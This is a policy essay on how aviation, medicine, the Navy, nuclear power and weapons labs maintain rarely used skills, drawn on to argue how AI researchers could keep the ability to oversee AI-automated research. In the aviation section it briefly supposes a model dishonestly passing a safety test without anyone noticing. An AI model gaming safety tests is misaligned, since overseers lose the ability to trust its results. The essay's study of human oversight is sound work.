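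The study was small and tested each pilot over a short period, so it couldn't track how skills fade. But accident records are consistent with its findings. In the 2022 circular, the FAA attributes a pattern of manual-flying errors during abnormal events to weak cognitive skills.

An earlier study by Michael Gillen found worse flying overall. It tested 30 experienced US airline pilots in a simulator on five manoeuvres, using only basic instruments. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, the circuits an aircraft flies while it waits. This ranking fits with Casner's results, because pilots usually fly take-offs by hand, while a holding pattern without a map takes a lot of mental work. *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reports that about three-quarters of the pilots said they practised basic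 instrument skills often, so either they judged their own practice poorly or it wasn't doing much good. A single test can't show that they had once been better.

*A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) examined the link between practice and performance more directly. Fifty-seven Airbus pilots flew a simulated 45-minute approach and landing using raw instrument data. They had very different levels of practice and training, and this difference had a significant effect on how well they flew. But the study compared pilots whose work had already given them more or less practice, and it treated practice and training together. The result supports the idea that practice helps, but it doesn't show how many hours a month a pilot needs, which a regulator would have to know to set a sensible quota.

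These studies cast some doubt on the recency requirement. Three landings in a simulator every 90 days mostly exercise hand-eye skill, which pilots seem to keep fairly well anyway. They do little for a pilot who needs to work out where she is after her map display fails. If research skills fade in a similar way, a rule that made AI researchers write some code by hand each quarter might preserve their ability to write code but not their ability to work out why an experiment produced a strange result.

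### Who pays, and why airlines accept the rules

Airlines bear most of the cost of required practice. They pay for instructors, simulator time and the hours pilots spend training instead of carrying passengers. According to *Flight Simulators* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, about 60 organisations, including airlines, training companies and manufacturers, managed the 1,181 simulators that the FAA had approved by the end of 2025. Training in a simulator costs less than training in an aircraft, and it lets pilots rehearse emergencies that would be too dangerous to try in the air.

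Suppose the required training adds 50 cents to the cost of each ticket. If only one airline provides it, that airline must charge more than its rivals or earn less. When the FAA requires it of every US airline from the same date, fares can rise together and few passengers have a reason to switch. Passengers then pay most of the cost, and training pilots puts no airline at a disadvantage. The requirement protects US airlines less on international routes, where they compete with foreign airlines that answer to other regulators.

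The rules also give a pilot grounds to refuse to skip practice. The recency requirement forbids the airline to use a pilot who hasn't met it, and separately forbids the pilot to fly. A manager who is short of crew can't simply ask her to put off her simulator session until next month, as a manager at an AI company could ask a researcher to put off practice. The rules are somewhat flexible. For example, an airline that can't get enough time in the required simulators may, with the FAA's approval, teach the manual manoeuvres another way for up to 12 months at a time, but it has to document the shortage.

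Enforcement relies on limited public money. In 1990 the FAA office that evaluates simulators had 23 staff for 190 simulators, or about eight per person. By the end of 2025 it had 25 staff and about 47 simulators per person. The office has coped partly by extending the time between evaluations from 12 months to as many as 36 for simulators with a good record. Two of the ten simulator operators that GAO interviewed saw potential safety problems in the longer intervals. GAO also found that the office lacked some essential skills, including in developing standards.

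An airline has reasons to discourage hand-flying on ordinary flights, even though it adds almost no working time because a flight takes about as long by hand as on autopilot. The drawbacks are mostly added risk and workload. A pilot steering by hand makes more small errors than the autopilot would, and her colleague has more to watch. If something goes wrong, the airline will have to explain why the autopilot was off. The benefit comes years later, if ever, and the pilot may be working for another employer by then. AI companies face the same incentives, and their practice also takes up research time.

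### Where the comparison with research fails

A landing is much the same task for every pilot of a given aircraft, so a regulator can expect a list of manoeuvres to stay useful for years. Research tasks, by contrast, change from month to month, and each company has its own tools. A fixed list has drawbacks even in aviation. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that the exercises may not reveal true skill. A 2013 NASA study cited by the Inspector General found that what pilots practised in predictable training sessions might not carry over to surprises in real flight.

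Flight simulators are also good enough to replace practice in a real aircraft, because engineers know how an aircraft behaves and the FAA checks that each simulator matches it. AI companies have no comparable way to practise discovering that a training run has gone wrong in a way nobody has seen before. Even in aviation, simulators have sometimes lagged behind new aircraft. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, no US airline had a simulator built for the MAX. The FAA had decided that pilots could train in existing 737 simulators, which did not fully replicate the new aircraft, according to Scovel.

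Aviation also has crashes to learn from. After the Buffalo accident, investigators could reconstruct what the captain did with the controls, and Congress and the FAA had a specific failure to respond to. But if a researcher wrongly believes that a model passed a safety test honestly, nobody may ever notice. Even with the evidence from the crash, the training rule took more than five years to go from publication to compliance. On the same timetable, a rule for AI developers published today would take effect in 2032, but some company leaders expect to have completely automated AI research by 2028.

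A researcher who supervises agents is probably most like a pilot who watches the autopilot, and aviation has made less progress on monitoring. A 1994 study by US accident investigators found monitoring errors in 31 of the 37 airline accidents it reviewed. Twenty years later, only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the Inspector General's staff read specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the staff that they didn't know how to assess whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft well, beyond listening for the call-outs pilots make to each other.

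## Does periodic recertification keep doctors competent?

US medical specialists also have to requalify every few years, but unlike pilots, who have to fly, most only have to answer questions. They renew a certificate in their specialty by showing that their medical knowledge is up to date, a process known as recertification or maintenance of certification. The evidence that recertification makes patients better off is weak, and since 2014 doctors' protests have led the boards that run it to drop or soften several requirements.

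### Why a voluntary certificate is hard to refuse

A doctor needs a state licence to practise medicine, and most states require a certain number of hours of continuing education to keep it. Private boards issue specialist certificates. The 24 member boards of the American Board of Medical Specialties cover 38 specialties and 90 subspecialties (ABMS, 2026). Most of the research on recertification, and much of the dispute over it, concerns the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies internists, who treat illness in adults, and subspecialists such as cardiologists. *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) puts their number at more than 250,000.

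No law requires the certificate, but psychiatrists who sued their board alleged that almost all medical organisations demand it for employment, for the right to treat patients in a hospital and for coverage by insurance plans, according to the law firm Zelle LLP's *The Seventh Circuit Affirms the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology’s Win*. Internists who had earlier sued ABIM cited the "economic reality" that they were unlikely to be hired without renewing, according to Competition Policy International's *Medical Board Wins Appeal of Antitrust Suit*. Both claims come from opponents of the system, but ABMS itself promotes certification as a credential that hospitals trust.

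This makes enforcement easy. A hospital can look up a cardiologist's certificate instead of judging for itself whether she has kept up with her field. The board doesn't have to inspect hospitals, and a doctor who lets her certificate lapse may find it hard to get work.

Certificates from the American Board of Internal Medicine used to last for life. Those issued since 1990 expire after ten years unless the doctor renews them, but older certificates remain valid for life. Kempen (2013), a critic of the policy, writes in *Maintenance of Certification* that the American Board of Medical Specialties made all its boards adopt a ten-year limit in 2000, although several had objected at first.

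Few doctors renewed their certification when they had a choice. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) found low participation among internists with lifetime certificates, and relatively low participation even among leaders of the profession. Those who did not take part may have thought the programme a poor way to stay competent, or they may have been busy.

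### From one large exam to many small ones

An exam every ten years encourages doctors to put off studying until it is near. Sandhu and colleagues report that, before 2014, 73% of the doctors enrolled in ABIM's programme did nothing towards renewal until the ninth year. ABIM therefore began to require doctors to earn 100 points from activities every five years and to complete at least one activity every two years. Some of the points had to come from practice assessment, in which doctors examined the care they gave their own patients.

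Internists responded with what *Board Certification* (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017) calls "open revolt". Nearly 23,000 doctors signed a petition against the changes, according to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, a critical history of the system. The fee for general internists had risen from $795 in 2000 to $1,940 in 2014, and many doctors felt they were memorising trivia to keep their jobs.

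ABIM gave way in February 2015 and suspended three requirements for at least two years, according to an announcement reproduced by KevinMD (2015), a medical blog. The largest was practice assessment, which looked at a doctor's own work and took a lot of paperwork. The other two covered patient safety and patients' views. ABIM also dropped a plan to list doctors who stayed out as "not meeting" its requirements. It kept the exam, which tested doctors' knowledge, as well as the number of points required and the higher fees.

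The boards have since made the testing less burdensome. ABIM reports that it now offers an open-book assessment in 17 specialties, with questions spread over five years. Doctors use it far more than the traditional exam, according to Medical Economics' *Maintenance of Certification*. Psychiatrists can take 30 short tests on medical articles every three years instead of an exam every ten years. Radiologists answer questions weekly.

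The consequences of failing have also become milder. ABIM told doctors in 2026 that no internist loses her certificate over a single failed assessment and that there is a one-year grace period. ABIM (2024) had already abolished the rule that doctors must earn points every two years, which let nearly 12,000 doctors it had listed as not participating regain their status if they met its other requirements.

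At least one rule has become stricter. In January 2026 the dermatology board set a passing score for CertLink, its assessment platform, though it also simplified the programme, according to ABD. Doctors must still complete one activity to improve their own practice, but only every five years.

Frequent questions probably help doctors remember more than cramming does. An open-book test also resembles ordinary practice, where a doctor can look things up. But it is a poor test of what she can do unaided, because a board can't easily stop thousands of doctors from using AI while they answer questions at home.

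### Do patients do better?

The cleanest evidence comes from internists whose duty to recertify depended on when they first certified. Those who certified in 1989 never had to recertify, while those who certified in 1991 had to do so by 2001. In *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014), Gray and colleagues compared 974 internists from the first group with 956 from the second. They studied the patients these doctors treated in 2001 who were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The exempt doctors had 69,830 of these patients and the others had 84,215.

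Gray and colleagues counted hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented. Between 1999–2000 and 2002–2005, the annual rate rose from 37.9 to 61.8 per 1,000 patients of doctors who had to recertify, and from 37.0 to 61.4 per 1,000 patients of exempt doctors. Both rates presumably rose because the patients were getting older. After adjustment, the estimated effect of the requirement was 0.1 more stays per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 fewer to 1.9 more. An effect of more than about 3% in either direction is therefore unlikely.

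Annual costs per patient grew by $167 less among doctors who had to recertify (95% interval $63.50 to $270.50), or 2.5% of the average cost. These doctors may have ordered fewer needless tests, but lower spending doesn't necessarily mean better care.

A smaller study in the same issue of JAMA, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, 2014), compared 71 internists who had time-limited certificates with 34 who had certificates for life. It used a year of records from four medical centres for US veterans, covering 68,213 patients. The study found no significant difference between the two groups on any of ten measures of good primary care, such as screening for bowel cancer and controlling blood pressure.

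With only 34 doctors in one group, the study could have missed real differences. The odds ratio for giving heart-failure patients a recommended drug was 0.98, close to no difference, but its interval ran from 0.61 to 1.6. The doctors with lifetime certificates had also, almost by definition, certified earlier, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of recertifying from that of experience. Gray's comparison largely avoids this problem because its two groups certified only two years apart.

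Later research has not settled the matter. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, a 2025 commentary, cites a review of 33 studies in which 16 linked recertification to better outcomes, 14 found no link and three found worse outcomes. The studies were too weak to support firm conclusions. Many compare doctors who kept up their certificates with doctors who did not, and conscientious doctors are probably more likely to keep theirs up. The same problem affects the finding that internists who pass the recertification exam on time face less discipline from state medical boards.

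Test scores seem to measure something that matters to patients. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) describes a study of half a million hospital stays under nearly 7,000 newly trained doctors. Those with higher scores on their first certification exam had fewer patients die or return to hospital, while the ratings they had received during training showed no such link. ABIM sells the exam, so it has an interest in publicising this result. Because the study covered new doctors, it shows that a test can pick out better doctors but not that repeating the test ten years later improves them. An AI company could likewise use a test to decide who reviews its riskiest experiments without expecting the test to keep anyone in practice.

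### Who pays for it

Sandhu and colleagues estimated that ABIM's 2015 programme would cost $5.7 billion over ten years (95% interval $3.0 billion to $8.3 billion). Fees made up only $561 million. The other $5.1 billion (90%) was the value of 32.7 million hours of doctors' time. The cost per doctor would average $23,607, ranging from $16,725 for general internists to $40,495 for specialists in blood diseases and cancer.

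Nobody had measured how long recertification took, so the estimate is based on assumed times of 14 hours in an ordinary year and 42 hours in a year with an exam. If the required activities took 20 hours a year instead of 12.5, the total would rise to $8.4 billion.

On the original assumptions, a doctor with one certificate spends about 17 hours a year on recertification, which is less than 1% of a 2,000-hour working year. Half a day a week of unaided practice would take an AI researcher about 200 hours a year, or twelve times as long. Doctors revolted over recertification even though it took less time, but they often had to fit it around their work and pay for it themselves. Researchers who practise during paid hours have less reason to object, but their employers have more because they are paying for those hours.

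Recertification may even have saved more than it cost. Sandhu and colleagues calculated that the programme would break even if it saved $2,692 per doctor per year. Each doctor subject to the requirement in Gray's study had about 88 Medicare patients in the sample, so savings of $167 per patient come to roughly $14,700 a year, or about $5,600 at the low end of the interval. This comparison is rough because it sets savings from an older version of the programme against the costs of a newer one, and it assumes that the requirement caused the lower spending.

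Any savings from recertification went mostly to Medicare and its patients, while doctors gave up the time. A doctor could therefore reasonably resent the programme even if it was good value for the country.

### Courts and rival boards

Doctors who sued over recertification have mostly lost. They argued that a board with a monopoly over certificates was illegally forcing them to buy a second product, the renewal programme. ABIM won on appeal in February 2021, and ABMS won that October. *Medical Specialty Board Wins Antitrust Appeal Over Credentialing* (Bloomberg Law, 2021) reports a wave of such challenges. The radiology board won the following year, according to *Radiology Board Defeats Antitrust Suit About Credential Programs* (Bloomberg Law, 2022).

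The psychiatrists lost in October 2025. The appeals court found that doctors would not realistically buy the board's renewal programme as a substitute for ordinary continuing education, because the programme took more time, money and effort. One judge dissented, objecting that the court kept demanding more detail in such complaints. Law360's *Emily Lazarou, et al v. American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology* records that the court refused to rehear the case in January 2026. These disputes were about competition law, so the boards did not have to prove that recertification improves care.

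A newer case has gone further. ABIM lets new doctors sit its exam only if an ABIM-certified training director vouches for them (Medical Economics, 2025). Osteopathic doctors, who have their own certifying boards, sued over this rule in December 2025. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice rejected ABIM's argument that antitrust law does not apply when professional bodies set standards (*Statement of Interest of the United States of America*, 2026). In July the judge let the monopolisation claim proceed and dismissed the others for now, according to ACOI, one of the plaintiffs (*ABIM Lawsuit*, 2026). The case concerns entry to the profession rather than recertification, but it could limit how far a private board may use its standards to keep rivals out.

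Doctors unhappy with recertification have gained more from rival boards than from the courts. The National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS) renews the certificates of doctors who first qualified through an established board. Applicants need a current licence and 50 hours of continuing education in the past two years, but they take no test, and NBPAS (2026) advertises that most applications take less than six minutes. It reports that more than 250 hospitals, insurers and other organisations accept its certificates. NBPAS claims to have certified over 15,000 doctors (*For Medical Staff Professionals & Credentialers*), far fewer than the quarter of a million whom ABIM alone had certified by 2015.

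The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, has named NBPAS as a source hospitals can use to verify some credentials, according to Medical Economics' *Alternative board certification group advances*. When Florida's medical board allowed NBPAS members to advertise themselves as specialists, ABMS objected that NBPAS had never given them an initial exam. NBPAS instead relies on the exam they passed for another board. The 50 hours of courses are a better reason to object, because they show only that a doctor attended.

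The weak evidence has helped NBPAS argue against recertification. Its website posts the veterans' study by Hayes and colleagues with a comment by its founder, the cardiologist Paul Teirstein, who says it shows that recertification has no impact on the quality of care. The study's confidence intervals are too wide to show that. But the boards were asking busy doctors for millions of hours and had no strong study of their own to cite in reply. A rule for AI researchers would start with even less evidence, and companies would have more money to fight it.

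### Counting mammograms

One part of American medicine does set a minimum amount of practice. Under Food and Drug Administration rules that date from the 1990s, a doctor who interprets mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, must have read at least 960 examinations in the past 24 months, or about nine a week. A doctor who falls short must stop reading alone until she has read, under the direct supervision of a qualified colleague, either 960 examinations or enough to bring her two-year total up to 960, whichever is fewer.

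This is a recency requirement, like the rule that pilots must make three landings every 90 days, but it requires far more practice. It also has the force of law, since a clinic needs federal certification to offer mammograms and inspectors can check its records of how many each doctor has read. A radiologist who sees patients all day can meet the requirement without setting aside extra time, which may be one reason it has provoked nothing like the internists' revolt.

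In a 2011 study in Radiology, Diana Buist and colleagues examined about 780,000 screening mammograms read by 120 US radiologists. Radiologists who read more mammograms per year called back fewer healthy women for further tests and detected a similar share of the cancers. Practice may have made them more discerning, or perhaps discerning radiologists end up reading more mammograms.

The study provides little evidence on whether 960 is the right minimum, because doctors well below it are not supposed to read alone. Britain's national screening programme has long expected its readers to interpret 5,000 mammograms a year, more than ten times the American minimum. Both countries want accurate readers, so the size of the gap suggests that the research does not support any particular threshold. The FAA had the same difficulty with hours of manual flying and advised airlines against quotas. The mammography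 rule shows that a regulator can set a workable minimum without knowing the best one, if people easily meet it in their normal work.

American clinics must also follow up abnormal mammograms and compare each doctor's readings with biopsy results at least once a year. This audit measures something closer to what patients care about than an exam or a count does. It might catch a radiologist who knows the textbook well but reads 1,000 images carelessly. But the required follow-up concentrates on abnormal readings, so it reveals much less about the cancers a doctor missed. An AI company that judged reviewers by the problems they reported would likewise learn much less about the problems they missed.

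Each measure can therefore mislead when used in place of another. An exam measures what a doctor knows, a count measures how many cases she has handled, and an audit measures how often she was right on the cases somebody followed up. The mammography rules combine a count with an audit and required education, which makes them a better model for AI research than ABIM's programme after 2015. But the count does not distinguish mammograms a doctor reads alone from those she reads with AI, so she could meet the requirement without any unaided practice.

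### Proposals for practising without AI

In a survey of US health-care workers that Scientific American reported in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the Association of American Medical Colleges that medicine could learn from pilots' regular simulator tests, though he doesn't think every skill is worth saving.

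More specific ideas appeared in 2026. Keren and colleagues proposed several measures, which Singh and colleagues list:

- settings in which doctors work without AI
- a minimum number of cases that a doctor handles without AI before she gets access to it
- access to AI in stages
- procedures that make a doctor commit to a judgement before she sees the AI's.

The minimum number of cases would mainly help newcomers. Unlike the mammography rule, it applies only once, and doctors who had met it could then use AI for everything. They would have learned the skill, but the rule wouldn't maintain it. Staged access has the same limitation. Experienced doctors would need the AI-free settings, or something like the "AI-off" practice that the European Society for Organ Transplantation recommends in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. The recommendation is for "periodic" practice, which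 could mean every week or every year.

Committing to a judgement first may be the most practical of these measures. It adds a little time to each case but needs no separate session. It would also leave a record of what the doctor concluded alone, which a hospital could later compare with the diagnosis. But she might try less hard if she knows the AI's answer will appear a moment later. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns of a similar problem, "operator's dropout", in which people who don't have to stay actively involved in an AI-supported analysis come to rely on it too much and make more errors.

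Working without AI could also harm patients if the doctor misses something the AI would have caught. The AI can easily check a mammogram afterwards, but a colonoscopy is harder to repeat. AI research is mostly like the mammogram, because a reviewer can examine an experiment alone and then run the AI's checks before anyone acts on the result. This takes the reviewer more time but gives the experiment the same protection as before.

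No US specialty board or medical regulator is known to have made any of these measures compulsory. The dermatology board's 2026 programme requires only its online assessment, one improvement activity, a licence and a fee. The psychiatry board asks for continuing education, one improvement activity and a test. The European and British documents are professional societies' advice, which hospitals can ignore.

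Boards have some reason to wait before requiring AI-free sessions. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish colonoscopy study, says there is no established solution to the loss of skill, and the later Norwegian results leave it unclear how much skill experienced doctors lose. A board that required the sessions now would be asking for doctors' time on thinner evidence than ABIM had in 2014. It could instead begin with a trial, randomly assigning some doctors to regular AI-free sessions and comparing how well they later work without AI. When Sandhu and colleagues called for a rigorous evaluation of recertification in 2015, internists had already been renewing their certificates for about 15 years.

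## How do armed forces and the nuclear sector keep up skills they rarely use?

A warship's crew may never fight, a reactor operator may never face a serious accident, and no American nuclear weapons designer has seen a full nuclear test since 1992. Governments and employers pay these people to stay ready anyway, with mixed results. US nuclear power plants make time for reactor operators to practise because a plant can't run without operators who have kept up their training. The US Navy also had strict training standards, but its ships based in Japan often sailed without meeting them. In 2017, two of those ships had collisions that killed 17 sailors.

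### What readiness reports leave out

Under readiness reporting, a military unit regularly tells its superiors whether its people and equipment could do their job if called on. American units rate themselves on staffing, equipment on hand, the condition of that equipment, and training. The overall grade normally equals the lowest of those four, so a battalion with new tanks but little training would usually get a low grade. The commander also judges whether the unit could carry out each of its main tasks, and can adjust the overall grade. The Pentagon sends regular summaries to Congress.

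The US armed forces have money set aside for training, but it is only partly protected. Congress pays for fuel, spare parts, flying hours and days at sea through each service's operation and maintenance budget, and planners estimate how much of each a unit needs for peacetime training. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress paid most of the extra cost of the fighting separately, so the services didn't have to take it from their training budgets. But the services can move money within operation and maintenance, and in the late 1990s the Army spent part of the money Congress had provided to train its divisions on other needs, such as running its bases.

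Readiness reports can mislead because commanders grade their own units, and a bad grade for training reflects on them. In a 2015 study, Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College found that officers routinely certified training that had not taken place. Many had little choice, since company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days, according to an earlier War College study. If an AI company required half a day of practice a week without reducing its researchers' other work, they might also report practice they hadn't done.

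### Ships too busy to train

The Navy's records clearly showed the problem. A ship's crew earns certifications by demonstrating that it can do particular kinds of work, such as seamanship, air warfare or undersea warfare. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), GAO's September 2017 testimony to the Senate, reported that the share of expired certifications for crews of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan rose from 7% in January 2015 to 37% in June 2017. By then, more than two-thirds of the expired certifications were at least five months out of date. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications for seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

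The US Navy set aside no time for the crews of its Japan-based cruisers and destroyers to renew their certifications. Its planned schedules gave these ships 67% of their time for deployment and none for training, while US-based cruisers and destroyers had 19% for deployment and 26% for training. The Japan-based crews trained while under way or in the short gaps between voyages, which Navy personnel called "train on the margins". With few exceptions, US-based crews completed their certifications before they deployed.

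Between 1998 and 2017 the Navy shrank from 333 ships to 277 but kept about 100 deployed overseas. It also increased the number of ships with home ports abroad from 20 in 2006 to 40. Pendleton explains that these ships spent more time deployed mainly because the Navy cut their training and maintenance. An AI company that drops practice to gain research days is giving up preparation for output in much the same way.

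The Navy's readiness manual required overseas ships to maintain maximum training because they might have to carry out complex operations at any time. But their crews had the least time to meet that standard.

US Navy ships could sail with expired certifications if commanders approved a risk mitigation plan, in effect a waiver, that listed what the crew was missing and how it would manage in the meantime. KJRH's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific Fleet* reports that certifications most often expired because of the ship's operational schedule. Each approval may well have looked sensible, since a mission was waiting and other ships with expired certifications had come home safely. The Navy's review, published in autumn 2017, found that crews and commanders had come to treat such exceptions as normal.

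GAO had warned about the missing training time in May 2015 and recommended a sustainable schedule. The Defense Department agreed and reported that year that it had drawn up new schedules, but in August 2017 Navy officials said the schedules for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan were still under review. The department broadly agreed with all 14 recommendations in the reports behind Pendleton's testimony but had carried out only one, and GAO had no power to stop a ship from sailing.

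In June 2017 the destroyer Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August the destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Sailors on the McCain thought they had lost steering when they had transferred it to another console by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that weak Navy oversight had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures.

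Training clearly mattered, but expired certifications alone can't explain the collisions. The Navy had cut crew sizes in the early 2000s, and some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week. Surface ships had also lost 6,603 days of training and operations to late maintenance over six years. And ships based in Japan spent more time at sea, often in crowded waters, so one would expect more accidents even with well-trained crews.

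### What the Navy and Congress changed

After the collisions, the Navy cancelled the existing risk mitigation plans and required the commander of the Pacific Fleet to approve any new ones. It set up a group in Japan, separate from the officers who assigned ships their missions, to oversee the training and certification of ships there. It also adopted a schedule with dedicated training time.

*Senate Hearing 115-733* records a request for ways Congress could help, including changes to the law. In the defence act for 2019, Congress limited ships to ten years in a foreign home port and required the Navy's inspection board to examine ships with minimal notice. Short notice gives a crew less chance to tidy up for an inspection, and a few days isn't enough to make up a year of missed training.

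The new rule on waivers may have mattered most. The commander of the Pacific Fleet is not really independent, since he also wants ships at sea. But he sees requests from the whole fleet, so he can notice when a third of certifications have expired, which an officer deciding about one ship cannot. He also has to accept the risk in his own name. The equivalent at an AI company would be to require a senior executive, rather than the manager with a deadline, to approve every cancellation of a practice session.

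Better control of certifications didn't guarantee skill. In early 2018 the Navy tested 164 junior officers in ship-driving simulators. Only 27 finished without raising concerns, and 29 raised significant ones. In 2003 the Navy had replaced a months-long course for new ship officers with CD-ROMs they studied on board. It later brought back some teaching ashore, but officers' experience still varied widely.

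GAO found in 2019 that the Navy had greatly expanded ship-driving training but lacked a sound way to tell whether the changes were working. In 2021, GAO reported that crews were still short-handed and tired.

### Reactor operators and the cost of a lapsed licence

Operators of US nuclear reactors face a stricter version of the recency requirement for pilots. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, according to the eCFR. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time working quarter. Under the same rule, a shift counts only if the operator holds a position on the crew that requires a licence, so sitting beside a colleague isn't enough.

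Operators who work regular shifts already meet the rule, so it mainly affects licence holders who have moved into planning, training or management. It takes 11% of their working time, slightly more than the half day a week in the earlier AI example, but the plant doesn't lose those hours because somebody has to fill that position anyway.

Before going back to work, an operator who falls short must complete at least 40 hours of shift duties under the direction of a licensed operator, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. The plant must also certify that her qualifications are current. This is a fairly easy way back after a short absence, and it gives someone a chance to notice what she has forgotten.

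Most shifts are uneventful, so they do little to prepare an operator for an accident. The rules therefore also require continuing training, in cycles of no more than two years. Operators take a written exam each cycle and an operating test every year, usually in a simulator where examiners can stage emergencies. An AI researcher's hours as a reviewer would likewise be evidence that she knows the current systems, but not that she could diagnose a failure alone.

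Plants can meet these requirements because they hire enough people. Many have five or six crews, so one can train while the others run the reactor. The ships in Japan had no spare crews, and at AI companies the people who would need to practise are often the ones everyone else is waiting for.

Skipping practice would also cost a plant more than providing it. Federal rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift, and without them the reactor has to shut down. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day. If an extra crew of ten costs $250,000 per person per year, the plant pays $2.5 million a year to avoid running short of qualified operators, which is less than three days' revenue.

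The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases inspectors at every operating plant and recovers most of its costs through fees on the industry. Unlike GAO, it can order a plant to shut down. A plant manager therefore has little to gain from putting off an operator's training, even when staff are scarce.

The present rules date from 1987, eight years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. No US power reactor has had such a serious accident since, but the industry also improved its equipment, control rooms and emergency procedures, so nobody can say how much practice contributed. One reason the rules have lasted is that practice doesn't slow a reactor down.

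### What weapons designers couldn't write down

Nuclear weapons design is closer to AI research, because it depends on a small number of experts who judge the output of complicated computer programs. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that documents can't preserve everything these experts know, because some of it is tacit, meaning that people can't fully put it into words, equations or diagrams. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't teach someone else with written instructions. If weapons design stopped and the designers retired without training successors, a country that wanted new weapons later would partly have to reinvent them.

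Some of the evidence comes from the wartime Los Alamos laboratory. By spring 1943 physicists already understood the basic science of the atomic bomb, and many expected the rest to be simple. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), which reprints the argument, reports that the laboratory was first planned for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of their work was on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

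The two sociologists also interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had programs of up to a million lines and the world's fastest computers, but the programs left out some of the physics, and designers adjusted them to match the results of real nuclear tests. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25% of it, and sometimes nobody knew why a program's answer was right.

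Designers therefore had to learn when to trust the program. Interviewees said that a newcomer with a suitable background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One estimated that the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976, while another put the late-1980s figure at about 70. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but gave up. Younger designers instead took their simulations to senior colleagues who had seen how real tests turned out.

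This is an earlier case of the paradox of supervision. The programs increasingly did the calculations, but the people who could judge the results had learned partly by seeing earlier predictions fail. New designers could no longer get that experience once testing stopped. AI researchers are better off in this respect because their companies still run experiments all the time, though agents now encounter many of the failures before the researchers do.

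Other countries' programmes also support the argument. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, note that the Soviet Union still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but its attempt to copy the bomb also took longer than the original and produced a noticeably different design.

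These delays had other causes as well. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. MacKenzie also acknowledges that some of the interview testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear tests, and that an elite whose jobs were at risk had reason to describe its skills as irreplaceable. Designers' judgement also matters most for highly refined weapons, which have less margin for error than simpler designs.

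AI researchers who argue for practice may face the same suspicion, since they are the best judges of whether their skills still matter but also benefit if the answer is yes. An employer could reduce the problem by testing whether skilled reviewers find more faults.

### Paying designers to practise

After it stopped testing nuclear weapons, the United States tried to maintain them through simulation and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* reports that senior laboratory managers still thought the weapons' reliability depended on expert judgement. They saw the simulations and experiments as a new way to build and test that judgement, though others have disputed this.

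By 2005, experience of designing a complete nuclear weapon was getting scarce. Linton Brooks then led the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that runs the weapons laboratories. He said the people still there who had taken a weapon from concept to service "could all be carried in one bus", according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. Most of them were already eligible to retire.

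Around that time, NNSA began work on a design called the Reliable Replacement Warhead, partly to give a new generation experience. Congress stopped funding it within a few years. Many members doubted that the country needed a new warhead, and the project's value as practice wasn't enough to keep it funded.

In 2015 Congress instead made practice an aim in its own right by creating the Stockpile Responsiveness Program. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program*, tells NNSA to:

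- continually exercise the skills and equipment needed for every stage of a weapon's life, from design to manufacture
- pass on knowledge and "direct experience" from one generation of designers and engineers to the next
- show from time to time that it could respond to a new need, for example by building prototypes, flying test hardware or planning how to certify a weapon without a nuclear explosion
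- shorten the time from design to prototype and production
- keep the ability to assess and build prototypes of foreign weapons when intelligence agencies need them.

The reference to direct experience matters because, if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, archives and lectures can't replace such experience. NNSA must also cover the programme and its workforce in a plan it updates every year, according to FedLexGraph's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*.

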